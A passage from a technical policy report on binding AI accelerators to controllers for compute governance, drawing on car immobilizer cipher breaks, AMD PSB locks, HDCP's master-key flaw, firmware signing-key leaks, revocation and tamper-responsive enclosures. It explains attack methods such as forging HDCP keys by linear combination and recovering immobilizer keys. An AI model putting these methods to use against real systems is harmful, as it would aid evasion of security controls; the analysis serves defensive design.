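Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, showed how weak this was. Texas Instruments kept the cipher secret, but the researchers worked it out from a rough published diagram and ordinary transponders' responses. The larger problem was the short, 40-bit key. Of about 1.1 trillion possible keys, a single 24-bit response leaves only about 65,000, and a second response usually leaves one. With sixteen programmable chips working in parallel, the researchers found a key in under an hour. They estimated that an attacker would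 need a PC and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment, and they started their own 2005 Ford Escape with a key that had no transponder. At the same speed, searching for a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

A longer key does not protect a flawed cipher. Verdult, Garcia and Ege, in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, examined another secret design used in most Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars. Its key had 96 bits, too many to search, but *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* describes three practical attacks that recovered it. Some of the weaknesses were in the cipher and others in how carmakers had configured it. The High Court in London blocked publication of the original paper in 2013, and USENIX, whose conference had accepted it, later released it as a supplement. An accelerator's designer can avoid these particular weaknesses by using the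 published algorithms that SPDM supports, with a different random secret in each part.

Replacing a broken immobilizer is harder than breaking one. Bono and colleagues noted that new keys for every affected car would be expensive, and that long production cycles could keep a better cipher out of new models for years. They also compared the car with SpeedPass, a payment tag that used the same transponder. The company behind SpeedPass checked payments online and could disable a tag if its use looked suspicious, whereas a car had to check its key offline. A GPU in an isolated data centre has the same limitation as the car, but a regulator who approves every new pair would have some of the payment company's advantages.

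The pairing procedure can also be a weakness. A driver who loses a key needs someone, usually a dealer or locksmith, to pair a new one with the car. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) reports that European immobilizers were nearly impossible to defeat in their first years, so thieves stole keys or hauled cars away on trucks. After about ten years, some thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics so that the engine would start without the original key, which meant they didn't have to break the cipher.

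### What immobilizers did to car theft

The European Union required immobilizers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Manufacturers had fitted them to different models in different years, mostly between 1995 and 1998, and van Ours and Vollaard used those differences to estimate the device's effect on theft. Comparing theft of old and new cars would have been misleading, because a car's age also affects its chance of being stolen.

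The study covered 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, using official records of thefts and registered cars. Each of the 3,597 observations was the theft rate for one model at one age in one year. The analysis controlled for calendar year, age, model and year of manufacture, and estimated the change in the logarithm of the theft rate when an immobilizer became standard.

Comparing cars with and without an immobilizer gave an estimate of −0.72. Some of that difference arose because thieves turned to older cars, for which the estimate rose by 0.26. Allowing for this displacement reduced the immobilizer's effect to −0.46. The working paper treats these figures as percentages, but they are changes in a natural logarithm. Converted, −0.72 is a 51% fall in theft (e^−0.72 is 0.49), 0.26 is a 30% rise in theft of older cars, and −0.46 is a net fall of 37%. The published version, *The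 engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%. It estimates that preventing one theft took 34 immobilizers at 50 euros each, a total cost of 1,700 euros.

A cheap device with imperfect cryptography prevented a great deal of crime, but the estimated effect was smaller for expensive cars. The working paper's estimates convert to a 53% fall in theft for economy cars and only 15% for executive cars, such as the BMW 5 Series, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Police investigators suggested that the device deterred joyriders more than professionals who stole cars to sell. An operator who wants to free thousands of GPUs from enforcement is closer to the professionals, and also owns the equipment, so nobody will report it stolen.

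Displacement would probably affect accelerators too, because a rule that covered only new GPUs would make older ones more attractive to evaders. The Dutch researchers expected replacing nearly all the cars on the road to take about 25 years. For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne's estimate for redesigned chips suggests a gap of roughly four to eight years.

### Phone parts and the right to repair

An iPhone's software compares the identity of a component, such as the screen or battery, with the one Apple recorded for that phone. A screen from another source might work but lose automatic colour adjustment, and a replacement battery might not report its condition. Some swaps have disabled fingerprint or face recognition. Apple has a security reason to check the fingerprint and face sensors, since a fake one might unlock the phone, but that reason is weaker for a battery.

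Apple has since relaxed the policy. In April 2024 it announced that repairers could fit some iPhone models with genuine parts from other iPhones, and that the phone would calibrate each part after installation. It also said that iPhones would restrict calibration of parts taken from a phone whose owner had locked it or reported it lost. This is a useful precedent for accelerators because it lets honest repairers reuse parts while making stolen ones less valuable.

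Oregon's *SB 1596* (2024) restricts parts pairing in consumer electronic equipment made after 1 January 2025. According to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596 A Staff Measure Summary*, manufacturers may not use pairing to reduce a device's performance or to show misleading warnings that the owner cannot immediately dismiss. The law is a poor fit for AI servers because it describes its subject as consumer equipment. Its definition is otherwise broad, and the International Sleep Products Association concluded in *Oregon House and Senate Pass Right to Repair Bill* that it would appear to cover some mattresses.

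Colorado's law is a more serious obstacle. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right to Repair Digital Electronic Equipment*, a manufacturer may not use pairing to prevent an owner or independent repairer from installing or enabling a replacement part, or to reduce the equipment's performance. This ban covers only equipment first sold or used in the state after 1 January 2026. Since January 2026, the general repair rules have covered digital equipment first sold or used there from July 2021 onwards.

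iFixit's *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* says that the law applies to servers in data centres. iFixit campaigns for such laws, but a failed attempt to narrow this one supports its reading. A 2026 bill would have exempted information technology intended for critical infrastructure, a category of equipment that includes servers and routers, as The Colorado Sun reported. Such an exemption would have had little purpose if the law did not reach servers. Cisco, which makes network equipment, testified for the bill, according to a committee record from the Colorado General Assembly. The state Senate passed it on 16 April, but a House committee postponed it indefinitely on 27 April, according to FastDemocracy's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026).

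A GPU that accepted a new controller only with NVIDIA's permission could therefore violate Colorado law. The risk would be lower if any repairer could get approval on equal terms, but the system would still have to refuse some replacements. The law exempts certain safety and security equipment, but it is unclear whether a governed server would qualify. It is also unclear how the ban would apply if a government agency withheld the approval. Legislators who wanted binding would do better to write an explicit exemption than to leave the question to a court. The exemption could cover only the accelerator and its controller, and not the server's fans, drives and power supplies.

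### Processors locked to one server maker

With AMD's PSB, the compute chip checks the board, which is the direction that binding requires. A small security processor inside the main processor examines the board's start-up firmware. If the server maker has turned the feature on, fuses in the processor permanently record whose signature to accept, and the processor will not start in a board whose firmware lacks that signature.

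Dell adopted the lock early for its servers, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* reports that Lenovo also used it in servers and workstations, in part to reduce theft. The lock is meant to stop attackers from hiding malicious code in the firmware, and its effect on resale is incidental.

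A processor that has started once in a Dell server with the lock enabled may not work in another maker's system, even if a reseller offers it as new. ServeTheHome called this "an enormous headache" for grey-market resellers, especially those who do not know about the feature. The lock also affects people who buy used processors for small businesses or home labs. A locked processor looks the same as an unlocked one, so a buyer may discover the problem only after installing it.

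PSB is too loose a binding, however. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* points out that the lock does not stop a thief who has another system from the same maker. A GPU locked in this way would run in any suitable tray whose firmware that maker had signed, including one sold without a controller. To prevent this, the maker would have to keep a separate signing key and use it only for governed trays.

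A main processor starts by running firmware from its board, so it always has code to check. An H100 needs no code from the server maker, so copying PSB into the GPU would not be enough, and a designer would still need a gate.

Security researchers used only software to run their own code on the security processor in EPYC Milan, one generation of AMD's server chips. They extracted the built-in secret used to derive its attestation keys, which would let an attacker forge attestation reports for any firmware version. They did not attack the PSB lock, but the same processor enforces it. A firmware update may block this attack, but it cannot replace a secret already copied from the fuses.

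Permanent locks also conflict with resale. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposed a one-way release, perhaps by blowing all the remaining fuses. The processor could never use PSB again but would work in any system with the feature turned off. This would suit an ordinary buyer, but it would give the owner of a governed accelerator an official way to remove the binding. A governed accelerator should instead return to a restricted, unpaired state when its owner sells it, and do no useful work until an approver pairs it with a new controller. Its resale value would then depend on the approver staying in business and treating buyers fairly.

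### How many replacements a large cluster needs

Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs shows how often an approver would be needed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a cause for each of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The table scales those involving GPUs to a cluster of 100,000, assuming the same failure rate per GPU:

requests per day = interruptions ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,000

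| Cause | Interruptions in 54 days | Per day at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 17.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 8.3 |
| Memory on the GPU die | 19 | 2.2 |
| GPU System Processor | 17 | 2.0 |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 0.7 |
| Thermal interface and sensor | 6 | 0.7 |
| Total | 268 | 31.0 |

31 requests a day is probably a better figure than 28. GPU causes make up 64% of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 paper, and the counts for all causes add up correctly to that total. The 58.7% share given in the paper's text would mean 28 requests a day.

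Newer data from Meta gives a similar result. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day from all causes. In the paper's records from a job on about 32,000 GPUs, 37% of interruptions had causes that correspond to those in the table. Together these figures imply about 30 GPU failures a day in the larger cluster. Faults in PCIe devices, a category that includes both GPUs and storage drives, could add as many as 14 more.

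The same paper reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the smaller job. With eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs would have only 29 interruptions a day, about 11 of them involving GPUs. Thirty requests a day is a sensible number to plan for, but the actual number could be a third of that.

Some interruptions don't lead to a replacement. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven hosts, and a GPU that fails once may work again after a restart. Repairs that keep the same die, such as replacing a component on the module's circuit board, don't need a new pairing because the GPU's identity stays the same. A high-bandwidth memory failure usually does need one, because the memory shares a package with the die.

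Failed controllers would add to the total. The Llama 3 run had seven interruptions from NICs, equivalent to 0.8 a day in the larger cluster. BMCs do not appear in the run's list of causes, perhaps because training can continue when one fails, which it could not do in a bound system. If 5% of BMCs failed each year, a cluster with 12,500 of them would have about 1.7 failures a day, and each new BMC would need pairing with eight GPUs.

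### Approving a new pair

If each request took 15 minutes to examine, one person could handle the thirty requests a day from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in an eight-hour working day. Ten million governed GPUs would require about 100 people, so a regulator would want software to approve routine requests and refer only the unusual ones to staff.

Operators could also tolerate a short delay in approving repairs. In ordinary synchronous training, one failed GPU can stop the whole job, but Meta shortens the interruption by keeping spare GPUs on standby. If the spares already have paired controllers, training can resume on them while a technician repairs the faulty server. If waiting for approval kept a server's eight GPUs out of use for an extra day per repair, 31 repairs a day would leave an average of 248 GPUs waiting, or 0.25% of the cluster. A week's delay would idle 1.7%, and an operator would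 certainly complain.

The operator, the manufacturer or a regulator could approve pairings. An operator who approves its own requests can pair any parts it likes, so the record protects only against outsiders. NVIDIA knows which identities belong to genuine GPUs, but giving it sole control would repeat Apple's problem with independent repairers and leave a regulator dependent on one company. A regulator could instead approve pairings using NVIDIA's list of genuine parts. Rival states could require signatures from both their regulators, which carries the same risk of delay as jointly signed firmware.

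A replacement could proceed as follows:

1. A technician installs the new part, which starts in the restricted state because it has no partner.
2. The new part and its intended partner authenticate each other. Each signs a request containing both permanent identities, a fresh random number and the next value of its own pairing counter.
3. The approver confirms that both parts are genuine, and that the new one is not already in another pair or on a list of stolen and retired parts.
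4. The approver signs a permit that repeats the contents of the requests and adds an expiry date.
5. Both parts check the permit and advance their counters. The surviving part erases the identity of the partner it has lost.
6. The operator sends the old part to an inspector. When it arrives, the approver issues a permit that lasts longer.

The counter prevents an operator from loading an old permit to restore a previous pair. It has to be in one-way memory, but it can be small. At 31 replacements a day across all servers, each server would average about one a year, so a few dozen fuses would be enough for the server's lifetime.

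An isolated data centre could exchange the requests and permits as files, as it would for operating licences. It could also hold a stock of spare GPUs that the approver had already checked. A thousand spares would last a cluster of 100,000 GPUs about a month. Each permit should still name the exact pair, so that the stock does not weaken the one-to-one rule.

Expiry dates protect against an operator who falsely reports that a fire has destroyed a server, then moves it to a secret site. The server's GPUs and controller still accept one another, and the regulator cannot make them erase their records because the operator will not reconnect them. They will stop working only if their permit runs out, so healthy pairs need expiring permits too. The monthly operating licence would be a convenient way to renew these permits.

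### Catching false replacement claims

An operator can gain from falsely reporting parts as broken, even if every new pair is genuine. If it reports a working controller as broken, it gets a replacement and can take the old one apart to look for secrets. It can also report working GPUs as broken and stockpile accelerators that the regulator believes are scrap. These GPUs remain restricted without valid permits, but they would become useful if the operator later found a way around the gate.

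A regulator who only counted failure claims would catch only careless evaders. A cluster that averages 31 genuine failures a day would have about 930 in a 30-day month, with random variation of about 30 either way. If the regulator investigated only when claims exceeded the average by more than three times that variation, it might miss 90 false claims a month. Even this requires knowing the normal failure rate, and Meta's own figures for it differ almost threefold.

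Fault logs are better evidence, but the operator produces them. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects data from every GPU at intervals of 5 to 20 seconds and looks for the machine holding up the job. To test it, they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. A regulator could use such a tool to check that a reported failure really disrupted a job. But an operator could still support a false claim by deliberately causing a fault in a healthy server, because that would disrupt the job too.

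The strongest check is to make the operator hand over the old part. If a GPU's memory has failed, its security processor can probably still sign an answer. An inspector could confirm the GPU's identity and order it to stay restricted until an approver released it, so somebody could still repair and resell it. A returned GPU that works does not prove fraud, because some faults appear only occasionally. Salpekar and colleagues needed up to several days to find the causes of some numerical errors. A regulator should be more suspicious if an operator's returned parts work much more often than other operators' do.

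A completely dead GPU cannot sign anything, so an operator might hand over a different dead GPU with the expected label and keep the working one. The repair trade in China suggests that broken H100s are not hard to find, but the operator would still need one for each GPU it hides. Inspectors can also select some returned parts at random for a more thorough examination. If they select one in ten, they will examine about three a day from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. An operator who made 50 false claims would then have only a 0.5% chance of avoiding every examination, provided that the laboratory could recognise a substitute.

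## Planning for a leaked key: the case of HDCP

Gates, pairing permits and operating licences all depend on somebody keeping a private key secret. The most important key in High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), the copy protection on video cables, became public in 2010. In HDCP, a player encrypts a film on its way to the display, and both devices need keys from a licensing company before the film will play. The company also publishes a signed list of devices it no longer trusts. An accelerator that waits for an attested controller would work in much the same way.

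### A shared key made by addition

Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), the licensing company's own specification, describes version 1. Each device has 40 secret keys of 56 bits each. It also has a public "selection vector", a string of 40 bits with exactly 20 ones, which serves as its identity. A session starts in four steps:

1. The player sends its vector and a random number, and the display returns its own vector.
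2. The player checks that the display's vector has 20 ones and is not on the revocation list.
3. Each device adds up its own secret keys at the positions where the other's vector has a one, and keeps the remainder after division by 2⁵⁶.
4. If both have genuine keys, the two sums are equal. The display uses its sum and the random number to calculate a 16-bit response, which the player compares with its own result.

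A toy version with four keys, two ones per vector and remainders after division by 100 shows why the sums match. The licensor's master secret is a table of numbers:

```
        1    2    3    4
   1   12   35   60   41
   2   35   27   18   53
   3   60   18   74    9
   4   41   53    9   86
```

The table is symmetric, so row 1, column 2 has the same number as row 2, column 1. To make a device's secret keys, the licensor adds the rows that the device's vector selects. Device A, with vector 1100, gets the sum of rows 1 and 2.

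| Device | Vector | Secret keys |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 47, 62, 78, 94 |
| B | 0110 | 95, 45, 92, 62 |
| C | 0011 | 1, 71, 83, 95 |

When A connects to B, A adds its second and third keys (62 + 78 = 140), which leaves 40. B adds its first and second keys (95 + 45 = 140), which also leaves 40. The results match because both devices have added the same four numbers from the master table, in a different order.

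The scheme is linear, so if one vector is a sum or difference of others, its keys are the same sum or difference of their keys. The vector 1001, for example, equals A's vector minus B's plus C's. Someone who has extracted the keys of those three devices can combine them in the same way to forge the keys for 1001, which are 53, 88, 69 and 27. These are the keys the licensor would have issued, and the forger can compute them without seeing the master table. With the keys of a fourth device, whose vector is 1010, the forger could make keys for all six possible vectors.

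### From forty devices to the master key

*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that the real scheme fails in the same way once an attacker has the keys of 40 suitable devices. A desktop computer could then recover the licensor's master secret in seconds. Forty devices chosen at random have a 29.5% chance of being suitable, but 44 have a 94% chance of including 40 suitable ones, and 50 have a 99.9% chance. Since the vectors are public, an attacker could use them to check whether devices are suitable before opening any.

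An attacker might not need to open any devices. The licence agreement let manufacturers buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so every licensee received far more than enough to reconstruct the master secret. Crosby and colleagues also proved that generating the keys differently would not have helped as long as devices combined them by addition. HDCP's designers had wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which is too few for conventional public-key cryptography. The researchers estimated that a secure design would fit in under 30,000.

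*HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, found no sign that the break had changed Hollywood's plans for high-definition television. In September 2010 someone posted the master key on a public website. CBS News' *Intel* reported that Intel, which created HDCP, had confirmed that the key could generate valid device keys but did not know who had posted it or how they had obtained it.

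Intel still expected HDCP to remain effective, because an unlicensed device would need costly custom chips and its maker would risk a lawsuit. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* argued that HDCP no longer worked as a security system, but predicted little change for consumers because mainstream manufacturers would probably keep buying licences. Cost and legal risk would protect accelerators less well, because an operator with thousands of GPUs could afford to develop a counterfeit controller, and one that already breaks an international agreement is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit.

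### Why the revocation list could not help

A revocation list blocks identities that the licensor knows to be compromised, but anyone with HDCP's master key could choose a new identity. There are about 138 billion ways to arrange 20 ones in 40 positions, and every arrangement is a valid vector. The 2012 specification for version 2 limits the basic list, the part every device must be able to store, to 944 identities. The licensor can extend the list, but not to billions of entries. A forger could also copy the vector of a popular television, so that revoking it would block honest owners' televisions too.

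Crosby and colleagues described a counterfeit display that would repeat whatever vector the player had just sent and calculate the matching keys. No revocation list could block it, because it would always use the player's own identity. They also considered having the licensor sign every vector. That would have stopped attackers from creating new identities, but not from copying existing devices and decrypting their traffic. In an earlier note, Crosby suggested issuing no more than 39 vectors in total, which would have kept the master secret safe but was useless for a mass-market product.

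### Version 2 and its flaws

Digital Content Protection LLC's *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System Interface Independent Adaptation* (2012) describes the replacement, which uses standard cryptography. Each display has its own private key and a certificate signed by the licensor. The player checks the certificate, chooses a random master key for the pair, and encrypts it so only that display can read it. The private keys have no mathematical relation to one another, so extracting 40 of them does not help an attacker calculate another.

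Version 2 also added a locality check to stop people from relaying films over the internet. The display has 7 milliseconds to answer a random challenge, and the player can try up to 1,024 times. Light could travel to a display 1,050 kilometres away and back in 7 milliseconds, so the check is far looser than the distance bounding that a gate would need. For HDMI cables, Granite River Labs (2021), a testing company, gives a limit of 20 milliseconds, long enough for light to reach a display 3,000 kilometres away and return.

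Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012), a cryptographer's blog post, described two flaws in version 2.1. The first was in a shortcut for later sessions, in which the display encrypts the master key it shares with the player and gives the encrypted key to the player to store. The encryption depended on a number the player chose, and players did not have to authenticate themselves. An impostor could therefore recover the master key from an earlier session and might then decrypt a recording of that session. Another researcher confirmed the problem on a Samsung television and phone.

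The second flaw was in the locality check, which had a separate mode for slow devices. The messages that selected the mode were unauthenticated, so an attacker between the two devices might put them in different modes, which would give a distant display unlimited time to prepare its answer. The licensor changed both procedures in version 2.2. SPDM's signed record of earlier messages already guards against the second kind of mistake, but a designer who adds a pairing procedure to SPDM would have to protect that procedure's messages too.

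### What a thief could do with each key

SPDM certificates avoid HDCP's linear flaw, but they still depend on the keys that sign them. The damage from a theft varies greatly depending on which key is stolen.

| Stolen private key | What the thief could do | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One controller's identity | Impersonate that controller | Revoke one identity |
| Controller firmware signing | Start altered firmware, though a gate that checks measurements would reject it | Retire the key on every controller |
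| Certificate issuing | Certify any number of counterfeit controllers | Revoke the issuer and recertify its genuine controllers |
| Root, the gate's anchor | Certify new issuers | Replace the anchor in every accelerator |
| Accelerator firmware signing | Sign firmware that has no gate | Make every accelerator reject the old key |

If the issuing key is stolen, the scheme is in the same position as HDCP in 2010, at least where the gate accepts any certified controller. One-to-one pairing is a valuable second defence. To make an accelerator accept a counterfeit, the thief would also need a permit from the approver, who could check the counterfeit against the manufacturer's records of genuine parts. The accelerator should store the paired controller's permanent public key and not just its serial number, because the thief could certify a new key under an old serial number.

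A leak of the accelerator's firmware key would do the most damage, because an operator with the key could defeat both pairing and revocation by loading firmware that omits the checks. A regulator would not normally control this key.

### How often signing keys escape

Leaks of firmware signing keys offer some evidence on how well hardware companies guard such secrets. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, a conference talk by Matrosov and Pagani (2025), describes four leaks at computer manufacturers.

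| Year of leak | Manufacturer | How the keys got out |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | LC/FC | In 6 gigabytes of firmware source code and tools published on GitHub |
| 2023 | AAEON | In source code that stayed on GitHub for about six months |
| 2023 | MSI | In 1.5 terabytes of data stolen by a ransomware group |
| 2025 | Clevo | In a firmware update package |

The MSI thieves asked for $4 million and began publishing the data when, by their account, the company refused to pay. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the data included keys for signing the firmware of 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a computer's firmware before it starts, much as AMD's PSB does. According to Decrypted Tech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*, Intel said that MSI had generated the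 Boot Guard keys itself. Even when a chip designer's check is sound, its security can therefore depend on how carefully customers store their keys.

A Boot Guard key cannot be replaced on a computer already in use, because the manufacturer has permanently fused the key's hash into the hardware. The owner can install new firmware, but the computer will still accept anything signed with the leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani add that a key leaked from one company can also be found in another company's devices.

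The AAEON leak led to the discovery of a wider problem, called PKfail. The Platform Key is the top key in a computer's Secure Boot system. AMI, the firmware company whose BMC code NVIDIA studied, supplied test Platform Keys marked "DO NOT TRUST" and expected manufacturers to replace them, but many did not. The leaked source code included one of the private keys, in a file with a four-character password. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it examined, covering almost 900 devices and 12 years of releases. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found such keys on servers, cash machines and voting machines as well as ordinary computers.

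A Platform Key is easier to replace than a Boot Guard key. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, recommends installing a firmware update from the manufacturer or using a tool that installs a new key. As of October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had detected almost no vulnerable firmware that year. This is encouraging for new releases, but it does not show how many owners of older machines had installed a fix.

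Some keys are public from the start. AMD used an example key from a US government publication to protect the microcode of several generations of its processors. Microcode is the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. Google researchers discovered this and could then create microcode updates that the processors accepted.

These cases can't be used to estimate the yearly risk of theft, because nobody knows how many keys stayed safe or leaked unnoticed. Several of the companies had been careless, storing private keys unencrypted or behind weak passwords, and a regulator should do better. But a key that could release millions of accelerators would attract thieves more capable than a ransomware group. A designer should assume that at least one important key will leak during the hardware's lifetime.

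### An offline root and many issuers

The root key should stay offline in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but does not release it. Its holders would use it only a few times a year, to certify the issuing keys that factories and regulators use every day. A thief who broke into a factory's network could then steal at most an issuing key.

Each issuing key should also cover a limited number of controllers. Ten million governed GPUs, at eight to a controller, need 1.25 million controllers. If each issuing key covers 10,000 controllers, the system needs 125 issuing keys. When one leaks, a single entry on the revocation list invalidates every counterfeit made with it. The 10,000 genuine controllers keep their private keys and need only new certificates, which the regulator can issue from the factory's records. HDCP version 1 had no issuing keys between the master secret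 and the devices, so its licensor had none to revoke.

Short-lived certificates limit how long a stolen key is useful if nobody notices the theft. A controller's certificate could last a month and be renewed along with the operating licence. Someone who steals an issuing key can put any expiry date on a controller's certificate, so the issuer's own certificate must expire too, perhaps after three months.

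An expiry date has no effect unless the hardware enforces it. Matrosov and Pagani found that 68% of the certificates in the field for one Intel firmware component had expired, though they did not consider this a vulnerability. An accelerator in an isolated data centre may not have a reliable way to tell the date. The regulator could instead number the months and put the current number in each licence, and the accelerator would reject certificates from earlier months. An operator could keep the old number by refusing the new licence, but the permitted hours would then run out.

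### Revocation without a network

Revocation lists can also arrive late because of disorganisation. In July 2024 Microsoft blocked some software that could bypass Secure Boot, but the industry's shared list omitted the change. According to Matrosov and Pagani, devices that relied on the shared list missed the change for about six months.

HDCP distributes its revocation list with new films, so the list reaches even players that are not online. Each list has a version number, and the player keeps the newest. For an accelerator, the operating licence can do the same job. The licence would contain a hash of the current list, and the GPU would refuse the licence until it had checked its controller and the controller's issuer against that list. If the regulator had revoked 1% of the controllers, the list would have 12,500 entries and take up only 400 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. The GPU would not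 have to store the list after the check.

The delay depends on how long a licence lasts. An operator who loads a 720-hour licence just before a revocation can keep using the revoked controllers until it expires. In that time, a cluster of 8,000 H100s could do 5.76 million GPU-hours of work, or about a fifth of 10²⁶ operations at peak speed. Weekly licences would cut this amount by three-quarters, but a technician would have to carry files four times as often.

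Version numbers also create a risk if the key that signs the lists leaks. HDCP's version number has 16 bits, so a thief could sign a list with the highest number, 65,535, and every device that accepted it would reject all later lists as old. An accelerator should keep a separate count for each signing key, so that replacing the key restarts the numbering.

### Replacing the root

Boot Guard's fused hash has no spare, but an accelerator could leave the factory with hashes of four root keys in its fuses. Caliptra's fuses can already disable individual keys. The holders would keep the four private keys in different places and use only one at a time to certify issuers. If that one leaked, they could replace it as follows:

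1. The holders of two unused roots sign an order to disable the stolen one.
2. The regulator includes the order in the next operating licence.
3. The accelerator checks both signatures and burns the fuse that disables the stolen root.
4. One of the unused roots takes over and certifies new issuers, which give the existing controllers new certificates.

The stolen root's signature must not count toward the order, or the thief could use it to disable the other roots. Four roots allow two replacements, because after that fewer than two unused keys remain to sign an order.

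The operator has to load the order, and will do so if it needs a licence. But if the licences depended on the stolen root, an operator with that root could sign its own licences and never load the order. Controllers and licences should therefore have separate roots. A thief with the controllers' root would then still need licences from the regulator, and the next licence would contain the order.

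A better protection for the licences is to require two signatures under separately held roots, which rival states might want anyway. If each root had a 1% chance of being stolen per year, each would have about a 10% chance of being stolen within ten years. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both in that time would be about 1%. It would be higher if both roots were kept in the same building or in the same model of security module. If an operator obtained both, the regulator could not disable the stolen roots by sending a file. An inspector would have to visit the data centre and load the order in person.

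## Fastening the controller and the accelerator together

Cryptography can show an accelerator which controller answered it, but it can't stop someone from removing a card from its slot. Accelerators already in service have no documented gate, so they may keep working after someone unplugs the controller. Even with a gate, an operator could move a governed NIC to a bench and relay its answers to the accelerator. Physical binding puts the accelerator, the controller and the wires between them inside something the operator can't open without being noticed or losing the accelerator.

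### Seals, meshes and self-destruction

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras found in nuclear monitoring, and note that data centres typically have the cameras already. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could build it sooner than one that does. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but opening a large share of a data centre's enclosures without leaving a trace would be much harder than opening one. Tamper evidence works only against an adversary who wants to stay hidden, since one acting openly would cut the seals and carry on computing.

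A tamper-responsive enclosure acts as soon as its sensors detect a break-in. One design embeds a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and continuously measures the mesh's resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a conductor. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances and rapid changes in temperature. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sensors, so that an attacker can't disable the response at a single point. They also recommend a battery to keep the sensors running when the server loses power.

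Erasing secret keys protects data but may leave the owner with a working accelerator. To stop an overt adversary, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before anyone can interfere with the response. Charged capacitors could do this by sending a destructive voltage into the chip, and a designer might be able to retrofit them. Antifuses, links that a high voltage permanently connects, could be spread through the die so that a wrong pattern of connections stops the chip from working, but they would have to be built into new chips. A more experimental method ignites nanothermite, a reactive material, on the chip's surface.

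False alarms would then destroy expensive hardware. If each of 100,000 GPUs had its own enclosure, and each enclosure gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the cluster would lose 100 GPUs a year. That is far fewer than the roughly 11,000 GPU failures a year that Meta's Llama 3 data imply for a cluster of that size. An earthquake or a cooling failure is more worrying, because it could trigger thousands of enclosures at once. A saboteur might also trigger them.

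The enclosure mentioned earlier offers a less destructive response. It relies on a physically unclonable function (PUF), which generates a secret key from the enclosure's physical characteristics. It needs no battery because damaging the enclosure destroys the key. But generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in around a millisecond. An attacker might also read the key from the chip's wiring while the chip is using it. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach that wiring without first breaking the PUF.

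A gate could make the accelerator depend on that key by requiring signatures from the paired controller, whose signing key the PUF would protect. Opening the enclosure would then stop the accelerator without damaging it, and an approver could later pair it with a new controller. This could work against overt as well as covert adversaries, but it needs both a gate and an enclosure.

### How much to put inside

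An enclosure can surround anything from one chip to a whole building. The table assumes that each GPU draws 1,200 watts, which Petrie and Aarne give as the maximum for NVIDIA's B200. It also assumes that about 31 of every 100,000 GPUs fail each day, the rate derived earlier from Meta's data. The heat figures exclude non-GPU processors, switches and other parts.

| Boundary | GPUs exposed by one breach | Heat from the GPUs | GPU failures inside | Off-chip controllers it can hold |
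|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 1.2 kW | One in 9 years | None, unless the controller is in the same package |
| Board with one accelerator | 1 | 1.2 kW | One in 9 years | One added to that board |
| Tray with eight GPUs | 8 | 9.6 kW | About one a year | The HMC, but not a BMC or NIC outside the tray |
| Rack with 72 GPUs | 72 | 86 kW | About eight a year | BMCs, NICs and the rack's switches |
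| Building with 100,000 GPUs | 100,000 | 120 MW | 31 a day | All of them |

The smallest boundary helps off-chip enforcement the least, because it can protect circuits on the die but leaves the BMC and NIC outside, where the operator can unplug them. To bind those parts to the accelerators in a server laid out like the DGX H100, the designer has to enclose at least the whole server.

Heat is the main difficulty at chip scale. If the protective layer is between the chip and its cooler, all the heat has to pass through it:

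temperature rise = heat × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

A plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick would add about 375 °C at 1,200 watts over an area of 16 square centimetres, assuming a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree. A material that conducts heat 25 times as well would add 15 °C. The layer must therefore be very thin and conduct heat very well.

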